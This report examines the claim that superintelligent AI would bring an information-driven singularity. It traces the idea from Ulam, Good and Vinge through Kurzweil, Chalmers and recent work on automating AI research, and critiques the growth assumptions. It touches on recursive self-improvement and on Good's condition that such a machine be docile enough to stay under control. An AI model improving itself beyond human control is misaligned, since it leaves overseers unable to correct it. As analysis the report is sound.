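# Superintelligent AI as an information-driven singularity, and what the claim assumes

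## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An artificial superintelligence would be an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and nobody has shown that a system meeting it exists. Many writers expect one to cause a technological singularity, a break in history after which human affairs would no longer follow familiar patterns. One version of this expectation attributes the singularity mainly to information. On this view, AI systems improve by learning from information, and a more capable system can collect more of it, produce more of it and learn more from what it already has. Each gain in capability would then help produce the next, and the change would happen almost at once.

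People sometimes call this an "informational singularity". The phrase has no settled definition, so anyone examining the claim has to reconstruct it from the most closely related arguments, which are about machines that design better machines and go back some sixty years.

### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a single sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The words are Ulam's paraphrase, from a passage about von Neumann's talk among friends, and do not mention intelligent machines.

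The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, sketched a machine good enough to design a better one and predicted an "explosion" at that point. The version that everyone quotes came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it is short enough to give in full:

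1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided the machine is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Some later quotations omit this condition.

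The first two steps are hard to dispute because they are a definition and an observation. The third goes beyond what they support, since they establish only that the machine could design a better machine, not how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If the first redesign improved a machine by 10 percent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on, the improvements would never stop, but the machine would never become even 25 percent better than it was at the start. An explosion requires a further assumption about the size and timing of the gains, which David Chalmers and others later tried to supply.

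Good's forecasts were mixed. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a prediction that looks rather good now that artificial neural networks dominate the field. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

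That refusal to guess became a central theme for the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. His main argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out on living animals, which is slow. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would bring about a future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

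Vinge thought that von Neumann, in speaking of a singularity, still had normal technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to it. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind is better in kind. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce a strongly superhuman mind, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, might not add up to any human insight.

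### Three senses of "singularity"

Three different ideas share the word, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a point at which a quantity in a model stops having a finite value. Hyperbolic growth reaches such a point because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Exponential growth never does, since something that doubles every year is still finite on any given date. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a famous 1960 model that fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and reached infinity by 2026. That year has come, the population is finite, and the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. A singularity is a property of the equation, and often it only marks the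 place where the equation stops describing anything.

In the predictive sense, a singularity is a point beyond which people cannot foresee what happens. Vinge calls it an "opaque wall across the future" and says science-fiction writers ran into it first. The usual comparison is to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. The defensible version of the claim is that people cannot predict in detail the choices of a mind much more capable than their own. Someone who holds the stronger view, that nothing past the wall is foreseeable, cannot consistently forecast either paradise or extinction, and Vinge himself uses analogies to guess at what lies beyond it.

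In the historical sense, a singularity is a break in human history that Vinge compares in scale to the rise of human life on Earth. Thorstad describes it as a break after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents.

A singularity in one sense need not be a singularity in another. Thorstad points out that if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That growth curve has no mathematical singularity, but if the measure of intelligence is meaningful, a thousandfold rise would surely be a break in history. The population model is the reverse case, because its equation goes to infinity but no break occurred in the world. The historical sense is the one that matters for the claim about superintelligence. The other two are relevant as possible evidence of a break, or as descriptions of what it would be like to live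 through.

### How authors combine the parts

Amnon Eden at first found it unclear what critics of the singularity were attacking. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) proposed that every careful account of the singularity has three ingredients: acceleration (some quantity grows ever faster), discontinuity (history reaches a turning point) and superintelligence. His own examples, however, include exceptions.

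| Account | What accelerates | Superintelligence | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him | Technology and ways of life | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Good | Machine intelligence | Yes | Implied: the last invention people need make |
| Vinge | Technical progress in general | Yes, and essential | Yes |
| The physicist Eric Chaisson, as Eden reports him | Energy flow per unit of mass | Yes | No |

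Chaisson accepts that progress is accelerating and may lead to something beyond human minds, but he sees no reason to rank that step, on a cosmic scale, above the earlier emergence of other complex systems. Similarly, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, but described it as part of one exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point.

People who agree on a discontinuity disagree about how long it lasts. Eden found accounts in which it takes a few hours and others in which it takes decades. The 2012 overview by Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describes it as "an event or phase". The overview also distinguishes two scenarios that the press often confuses. In one, software becomes superintelligent, and in the other, people do, by enhancing their own minds. This report covers only the first.

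Thorstad states the hypothesis slightly differently, in a form that is easier to test. In this version, the growth of a named quantity accelerates, and the acceleration leads to a discontinuity in history. An author who uses this form has to say what is growing. Eden's survey lists intelligence, computations per second per dollar (Ray Kurzweil's choice), economic output and energy flow as candidates, but not information. Because the informational version is about a resource rather than a quantity that grows, as in the established versions, its defenders still have to explain how the resource produces such growth.

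Intelligence is also hard to quantify. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat it as one-dimensional, as though all minds could be ranked on one scale, and that neither discusses intelligence at length. Thorstad accepts the concept for the sake of argument and disputes the growth claims instead.

### Data, information, knowledge and compute

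Data are recorded observations, text or results that developers can use to train a system. Information is what reduces uncertainty about something. People can easily confuse the two because computers store both in the same units.

A novel of 500,000 characters fills about half a megabyte. A million copies contain half a terabyte of data, but a reader who has finished one copy learns nothing from the others except how many there are, and writing down that number takes about twenty bits.

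A bit is the information gained by learning the result of one fair coin toss, which has two equally likely outcomes. Three tosses have eight equally likely sequences and yield three bits. More generally, in the theory Claude Shannon published in 1948, learning that an event with probability *p* has occurred yields log₂(1/*p*) bits, so less likely events yield more. A coin with two heads yields no information. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields 0.15 bits when it lands heads and 3.3 bits when it lands tails, or about 0.47 bits per toss on average.

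Shannon's measure ignores usefulness. A page of random letters contains many bits because each letter is hard to predict, but a reader learns nothing about medicine or physics from it. When someone says that an AI system needs more information, it helps to ask what that information is about.

Knowledge is information that a person or system can use, and turning information into knowledge may take work. Suppose someone multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes only the product. The product fully determines the two primes, so in Shannon's sense anyone who has it lacks no information about them. Finding them may still take years of calculation. That calculation requires compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and to test ideas. More compute can therefore sometimes yield new knowledge from old data, and how much it can yield is one of the main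 questions the informational claim depends on.

Training a current AI model involves all of these. The model behind a chatbot is a mathematical function with billions or more of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers run text through it in short pieces called tokens, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The standard penalty for a bad prediction is the surprise of the actual token, which can be measured in bits, so this stage literally makes the model less surprised by text. The later stage, called reinforcement learning, works by trial and feedback. The model attempts a task, such as writing a piece of software. A person, another model or an automatic test scores the attempt, and the training program makes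 successful attempts more likely. In this stage the model produces much of its own training material. New information comes from the tasks and the scores, and a bare pass or fail carries at most one bit, however long the attempt.

### The four assumptions

The full claim depends on four separate assumptions, and people who accept one often reject another. For example, people who expect automated AI research to drive the singularity don't need the assumption about information, and most people who expect no singular moment reject at least one of the other three.

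1. **Growth is singular.** Some relevant quantity would have to grow so that, if the model held, it passed every finite level before a finite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so in practice the growth would have to follow such a curve for long enough to make "moment" the right word. Steep exponential growth does not meet this standard, though it might still transform the world.

2. **Information is the main resource.** Progress would have to depend chiefly on getting more information, with compute, energy and the time that experiments take mattering less. The example of the prime numbers shows that this cannot hold for every kind of problem. It might hold for the problems that matter most.

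3. **Self-improvement sustains itself.** AI systems would help to build better AI systems, which would help to build better ones again, and each round would have to make the next at least as productive. This is the part of Good's argument that his premises leave open.

4. **Capability quickly becomes change in the world.** A system that can design a drug or a factory has not yet cured anyone or produced anything. Vinge thought that progress without superhuman minds would leave "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The assumption is that superhuman minds would get rid of the delay as well as add to the riches.

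## The view that information drives the singularity

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has written about the singularity for decades, has developed this view most fully. He argues that the history of the universe is a history of information, and that change speeds up each time something appears that can store and process information better than what came before. On this view, superintelligence is the next step in that process.

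### The six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divided this history into six epochs, which he called "stages in the evolution of information" in an interview with Big Think. He holds that each epoch creates the next through its own information processing. The descriptions in the table follow his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

| Epoch | What holds the information | What is new |
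|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Molecules, above all those with carbon, can represent elaborate information |
| 2. Biology and DNA | DNA | One molecule can describe a whole organism |
| 3. Brains | Nerve cells | Animals store and process information while they live |
| 4. Technology | Papyrus, hard drives and everything in between | People keep information, and work on it, outside their heads |
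| 5. The merger of human technology with human intelligence | Brains connected to computers | People think with the speed and memory of machines |
| 6. The universe wakes up | "Computronium", matter that computes as densely as possible | Intelligence spreads beyond Earth |

By Kurzweil's count, humanity is in the fourth epoch and will enter the fifth when a machine passes a strict version of the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in a text conversation. He expects this to happen by 2029 and the Singularity to follow around 2045. He forecasts that people will connect their brains to AI and become superintelligent along with it, but his explanation of why change accelerates would work just as well for software alone.

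Kurzweil often contrasts evolution, which added roughly one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, with the computing power that a dollar buys, which now doubles about every sixteen months. This compares a volume with a price, and nobody knows how many cubic inches of brain matter one doubling equals. His epochs arrange history in a suggestive order but don't explain why the pace should keep rising. He has a separate theory for that.

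### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, set the theory out in an essay. It has four main steps:

1. The best methods from one stage of an evolutionary process help to build the next stage. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so the work goes faster each time.
2. Success attracts money. As computing gets cheaper people spend more on it, and the extra spending speeds up progress again.
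3. Any single method runs out. It improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, which on a graph looks like a stretched S.
4. A new method then takes over. Computing had already gone from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and the overall curve kept rising.

His main evidence was a graph of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much speed each gave for $1,000. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth was faster than exponential because the doubling time was shrinking.

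He argues that other fields join this curve once they become information technologies, meaning that their main work becomes reading, storing and changing information. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he said that the project looked hopeless at its halfway point because researchers had collected only 1 percent of the genome, but the amount of genetic data was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1 percent into more than 100 percent. By the time of his 2024 book, the cost of sequencing one person's genome had fallen by about 99.997 percent. He expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, to follow the same course.

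The genome example is strong evidence about sequencing DNA but much weaker evidence about the rest of biology. Kurzweil's 2005 book recounts a 2003 conference at which James Watson, the codiscoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a single gene, and that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. No such drug had arrived by 2015. The weight-loss drugs that later succeeded work largely by making people want less food. Researchers had the relevant information, but they still had to turn it into a safe treatment, and that work did not double in speed every year.

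Kurzweil's figures also allow a check on computing, his strongest case. The formula he fitted to the curve in 2001 implies that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. His 2024 book gives the actual improvement since 2005 as about 11,200 times. This is still rapid exponential growth, with a doubling about every sixteen months, but he had put the doubling time at one year in 2001. The doubling time has not shrunk as he predicted, which counts against his theory of accelerating returns.

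Some critics also object to Kurzweil's longer timeline, which runs from the first cells to the personal computer, saying he picked the milestones to fit the curve. He replied by plotting fifteen lists of important events, most of which other people had compiled for other purposes. The sources included Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The lists showed the same acceleration, so he can't have produced it by cherry-picking.

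The reply addresses personal bias, but not a bias that all the list-makers might share. His charts plot how long ago an event happened against the time until the next event, both on scales where each step is a factor of ten. If someone lists a few big events from the last century, a few from the last thousand years and a few from the last ten thousand, simply because people know more about recent times and divide them more finely, those events will fall along the same sloping line whatever the true pace of change was. Fifteen people with this habit would agree with one another and find the acceleration peaking in their own lifetime, as would fifteen people who made their lists in 1800. The computing graph is much less open to this doubt, because a machine's speed and price don't depend on anyone's sense of what matters.

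### Digital information as an evolutionary transition

Biologists have their own list of turning points, and it offers the informational view some independent support. Evolutionary theorists speak of "major transitions", in which life acquired a new way to store information and pass it on. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, argue that digital information is bringing about another one. They compare four carriers of information:

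| Carrier | Errors in copying | Largest amount in one place |
|---|---|---|
| RNA, before 3.8 billion years ago | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | About 30,000 base pairs, as in today's RNA viruses |
| DNA | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 billion | About 100 billion base pairs |
| Culture | Many in speech, fewer in handwriting, fewest in print | About 100 million words, as in an encyclopedia |
| Digital code | From 1 in a million to 1 in 10¹⁷, as the user requires | Well over 10²⁴ bytes |

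Bigger and more faithful stores allowed more complicated things to evolve. RNA copies itself too sloppily to describe an elephant.

The case for including digital code on this list rests on five comparisons with genes. People store it, and the amount stored doubled about every 2.5 years for three decades, reaching about 5 zettabytes (5 × 10²¹ bytes) in 2014. Machines copy it almost perfectly. It affects the world when a program sets a price or controls a pacemaker, much as genes do when they build a body. Some pieces spread widely while others disappear. It also varies, because people and programs combine old pieces into new ones.

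The last two processes run faster than their biological counterparts. A useful mutation arises by chance and takes generations to spread, whereas an editor can deliberately correct a mistake in an encyclopedia article and pass on the correction at once. People can also in principle combine any file with any other, but an oak and a trout cannot exchange genes.

Gillings and colleagues also estimate that if digital storage kept growing at 30 to 38 percent a year, it would match all the DNA in all the cells on Earth in about 110 years. That figure is right for 38 percent growth, but at 30 percent it would take about 135 years. The comparison proves less than it seems to, because both totals count copies of the same data. Nearly every cell in a human body carries the same genome, and digital storage is full of duplicates too. Nobody knows how much distinct information either total contains.

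A more serious difference between a genome and a hard drive is that digital code cannot yet make more of itself without people who mine the metals, build the chips and pay for the electricity. The paper responds that an animal without energy can't reproduce either. That is true, but most animals find their own food.

If the comparison does hold, it supports a historical break that could happen without any single moment marking it. The three researchers think the transition is already under way, and they expect biological and digital information to become increasingly integrated, as partners or as competitors. They leave the results open, listing what will emerge from the new stage as "Unknown" in their table. Earlier transitions took a very long time by human standards, but this one could be far quicker.

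### Whether data is the fuel of AI

An everyday version of the informational view is the saying that data is to AI what fuel is to an engine. The saying has some truth to it. A model is useless without training data, and Kurzweil credits "big data", along with better algorithms, for AI successes that came sooner than experts expected. In 2001 he forecast that computers would learn to read in the second decade of the century and would then work through all the world's literature. The models behind today's chatbots came close to that on roughly his schedule, and they are probably the best evidence for the informational view.

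But training does not use up data the way an engine uses up fuel, although developers may still run short of new text. Many laboratories can train on the same encyclopedia at the same time, and Gillings and colleagues note that another copy costs almost nothing.

What a model learns is just as easy to copy. Kurzweil describes how his team spent years training one computer to recognise speech, with thousands of hours of recordings and many corrections. After that, any other computer could download the trained patterns in seconds. A person who learns French can't pass it to a friend that way, and the friend has to start from the beginning. Ease of copying is a better argument for rapid change than the fuel comparison, because a resource accumulates when people can share it without losing it.

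The comparison also fails in a second way, which weakens the informational view. A tenth textbook on the same subject adds little to the other nine, whereas each litre of petrol contains as much energy as the last. The number of bytes in a collection is therefore a poor guide to what a model can learn from it.

How much an AI gains from data also depends on how it learns. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that current AI needs so much data because it uses data inefficiently, not because data is scarce in absolute terms. His main example is that a neural network trained on a new task tends to lose what it learned from the old one. Developers can prevent this by mixing the old examples back in, but then the amount of training data grows with everything the system has learned. People can learn their way around a new kitchen without forgetting how to cook. If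 Erden is right, a better learning method could improve AI as much as a great deal of new data would, and the scarce resource would be the method rather than the data.

If anything in a data centre deserves to be called fuel, it is the electricity.

### From more information to more capability

The full informational claim assumes that because stored information grows exponentially, the capability of the systems that learn from it should too. Supporters often make this inference without comment, but whether it holds depends on how much capability each addition of information brings.

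Suppose that the data available to a system doubles every 2.5 years, and that each doubling adds five points to its score on an open-ended scale of ability. The data then grows exponentially, but the score rises linearly, by two points a year. If each doubling of data instead doubled the score, the score would grow exponentially too. Both cases are consistent with what is known about the growth of storage.

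Kurzweil's own mathematics shows how much depends on this. In his simplest model, *V* is the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He makes two assumptions:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *aW*.
- Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so d*W*/d*t* = *bV*.

Together, these assumptions give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it. This result depends on the first assumption. If engineers instead need four times the knowledge to make a computer twice as good (*V* proportional to the square root of *W*), and nothing else changes, computing power grows linearly.

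Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, if one innovation doubles a chip's speed and another triples it, together they make it six times as fast. This is reasonable for computer hardware, and the measured growth was exponential. But the measurements can't show whether his assumption is right, because spending on computing also grew exponentially, as he points out, and with exponential spending even the square-root version produces exponential growth in computing power.

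*W* stands for useful knowledge about one subject, not the amount of stored data, and turning data into such knowledge takes further work. The neuroscientist David Linden raised this objection to Kurzweil's hopes for brain science, arguing that researchers collect biological data at an exponentially growing rate while their insight grows only linearly.

In many cases in nature, ability does not rise in proportion to information. The largest known animal and plant genomes have at least twenty times as many base pairs as a human cell, according to figures from Gillings and colleagues, but the plants have no remarkable abilities as a result. An estimate described in Big Think puts the signals passing between all living cells on Earth at 10²⁴ bits a second, and none of this signaling requires a mind. A small difference in information can also accompany a large difference in ability. Kurzweil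 himself remarks that the genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans is only a few hundred thousand bytes, less than the text of a long novel.

Machines also need more than computing power. By 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could together carry out more than 10¹⁸ instructions a second, at least ten times the higher estimates of what one human brain performs. But nobody could have made them do what one person does, because nobody knew how to write the software.

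Kurzweil's law concerns the "order" of information, meaning how well it fits a purpose, rather than its quantity, so the plants are not a counterexample. But there is no general way to measure order except by looking at how well things work. If rising capability is the only evidence that order has risen, then order can't also explain the rise in capability, and growth in the world's hard drive storage is little evidence of either.

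### How much information the world can hold

Even if capability did grow with storage, storage can't grow forever. When critics said that exponential trends always run out of resources, as rabbits in Australia ran out of food, Kurzweil replied that evolution draws on a less limited resource, the ever better tools that each stage leaves to the next. But tools still need matter and energy, which would eventually run short.

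Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor to achieve the point*, estimated when the internet would need all the world's electricity. ("Noosphere" is an old word for the sphere of human thought, which he identifies with the internet.) He assumed that the information in data centres doubled every two years and that information technology used 2 percent of the world's electricity, the output of 30 nuclear power plants. He concluded that the internet would need the output of 1,500 plants, equal to the world's entire electricity supply, by 2062 or 2063 and would then collapse, so current technology could not bring about a singularity.

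His date does not follow from his growth rate. Going from 2 percent to 100 percent takes between five and six doublings, so if electricity use doubled every two years along with the data, the crisis would have come after about eleven years, around 2025. His own figures for power, however, rise by 30 plants a year, which is linear growth. The corrected date has passed without the crisis, so electricity use did not grow as fast as data, as the argument requires. The figures in Gillings and colleagues suggest this was because each byte came to need much less energy. In ten years, storage grew about sixteenfold, while data centres' share of the world's electricity use rose only from 1 to almost 3 percent.

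Physics allows that to continue for a long time. In theory, only erasing information has to use energy, and the minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is tiny. At room temperature, erasing all 5 zettabytes of 2014 would take about 115 joules, which a 100-watt light bulb uses in just over a second. Real machines use far more energy than this, and for now their power use is a serious practical problem, but the laws of physics don't require it to be so high.

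Matter sets a firmer limit. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. If each bit needed one atom and storage kept doubling every 2.5 years from its 2014 level, all of Earth's atoms would be in use by around 2240. The observable universe holds about 10⁹⁰ bytes, according to an estimate that Gillings and colleagues cite, and the same growth would fill it by about 2580.

These dates rule out endless exponential growth and, even more clearly, infinite growth, but they are much too late to prevent something dramatic from happening this century. Kurzweil made much the same point in 2001, when he expected the limits of matter and energy to become an issue within a couple of centuries.

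Kurzweil has never claimed that anything would become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes a 2003 exchange between Kurzweil, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In it, Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how anyone would get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He preferred an equation whose solution is doubly exponential, so it grows faster than any ordinary exponential but is finite on every date.

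Kurzweil, the best-known believer in the Singularity, rejects the first of the four assumptions, that growth is singular. In his books, "singularity" is a metaphor for change too fast for present-day minds to follow, which puts him in the predictive and historical camps. But even doubly exponential growth requires ever-shorter doubling times, and his own figures for computing since 2005 don't show them.

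## The view that automated AI research drives the singularity

Other writers who expect an explosion think that AI improves mainly because researchers find better ways to build it, and that good researchers are scarce. If AI systems could do the research themselves, the shortage would end, and each improvement would make them better at finding the next. Data still matters on this view, but mostly as one of many things researchers can improve.

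Good proposed the idea, and the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap in it. More recent authors have kept Chalmers's outline but replaced his increasingly intelligent machine with the more ordinary idea of a very large research staff.

### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is about as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

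1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence follows. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows for a fairly slow process. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought that if an explosion didn't happen, the most likely reason would be a defeater of the last two kinds, in which someone decides not to continue.

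He gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Only creatures on planets that had such luck would exist to consider the question, so we can't infer from our own existence how easily intelligence evolves.

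The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar problem, because a more accurate simulation is no smarter than the original brain. Machine learning looks much more extendible. Developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and they have done both repeatedly since Chalmers wrote.

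The third premise describes the explosion. Suppose an AI+ designs a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, that successor does the same, and so on. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. This requires what Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gain instead halves with each generation, intelligence levels off.

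Chalmers defended the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, but that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The example shows that a somewhat better designer can produce a much better product. But the thesis also requires the product to be a better designer, and Turing's computers could not design computers.

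Chalmers noted that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, for as many generations as superintelligence requires. That makes it easier to believe, but it still needs evidence. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper *The Singularity*, Chalmers described the thesis as the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

The same reply includes a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen, perhaps because the pupil's brain limits what even a brilliant teacher can achieve. The parody has the same form as the original, so the form alone can't establish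 that there would be an intelligence explosion. Anyone who expects one has to identify some fact about AI design that makes it different from teaching.

Chalmers also answered critics who, like Müller, doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, by replacing it with two abilities. The first, *G*, must help a system create systems with more of *G*. The second, *H*, is something people care about that rises when *G* rises. Programming skill is his example of *G*, and some kind of reasoning could be *H*. This version needs no general scale of intelligence, but it can fail in a new way, because machines might become extremely good at programming while their ability to run a hospital or make peace hardly improves.

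### A growing staff in place of a cleverer machine

In a footnote, Chalmers mentions another route, which he calls a "population explosion" and which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had discussed in 1985. The number of artificial researchers could grow very quickly, even if none of them got cleverer. This route has become central to the modern argument because a company can copy artificial researchers, unlike human ones.

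Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this view in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research and development (R&D) while the amount of computing hardware stayed the same. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that in 2025 a company could already run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, each writing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years.

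These copies would improve the software, and better software would let the same computers run more copies. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a deliberately simple model that starts with one artificial researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the computers can run two researchers. The next doubling requires more papers, because the researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

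| Papers needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first three doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as many | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | Progress fizzles out |
| Twice as many | 2, 2 and 2 months | Steady exponential growth |
| One and a half times as many | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Progress explodes |

In the last case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months if the model held. Forethought does not expect this to happen, because physical limits would slow progress first.

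In this model, an explosion requires the research workforce to grow faster than the problems get harder, which people can at least try to measure. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, though more of them point to acceleration. The explosion doesn't depend on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because the model holds each researcher's ability fixed. Real AI systems would presumably become more capable as well as more numerous, which would strengthen the feedback loop.

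The model assumes that AI can do every part of the research, including having the ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that AI can yet produce truly new ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind today's chatbots), but thinks it could keep improving itself without them, only more slowly. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, he argues that such ideas are rare and that the field mostly advances through a routine. Researchers take a working system, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. He estimated at least a 60 percent chance that AI R&D will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

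If Clark is right about routine work, automation could advance AI a long way through engineering skill alone. But he may be underrating rare ideas like the transformer, which made much of the later engineering possible. If the progress that follows each such idea eventually runs out, even a huge staff of excellent engineers would have to wait for the next one.

### What the 2026 paper claims

The most prominent statement of the view came in September 2026 from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* By an intelligence explosion they mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their main concern is a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code without any more hardware. They describe a mechanism with two parts:

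1. AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which enlarges the effective research workforce.
2. This workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

Earlier technologies had loops like this too. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the work it does. People still did most of the research in the earlier cases, so a better tool sped up only part of it. As AI takes over a larger share of the tasks, each advance speeds up more of the work on the next one. With full automation, they say, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

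They also offer a thought experiment. If AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if the researchers worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically. From this they infer that adding many researchers should speed it up. The slowdown is plausible, but the speedup doesn't necessarily follow, because adding researchers may bring diminishing returns, just as hiring ninety more cooks in a restaurant that has ten would mostly crowd the kitchen.

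The paper's 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Clark, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek also signed. The list shows that the idea is no longer confined to enthusiasts, but it is not independent confirmation of Forethought's argument, because Eth and Davidson are also on it. Some signatories work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know more than outsiders about how that is going but also have an interest in people believing that it will succeed.

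The paper's claims are more cautious than its title might suggest. The signatories say that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. They describe an explosion as possible, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one. They also don't expect infinite growth, which some of the equations imply but which they call impossible in practice. They allow that AI systems far better than people might not greatly accelerate technology as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Citing the paper as support for a singular moment therefore overstates its claims.

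### How large the workforce could be

Chan and colleagues estimate that the compute available to one leading developer could support a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers. The calculation starts from OpenAI's capacity to run its models, which is enough to produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. They then need to know how many tokens correspond to one day of a researcher's work. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives

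10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or about 20 million researchers. To allow for uncertainty, they let the tokens needed for a day's work vary from 50,000 to 5 million, which gives a range from 200 million researchers down to 2 million. Leading companies currently employ thousands.

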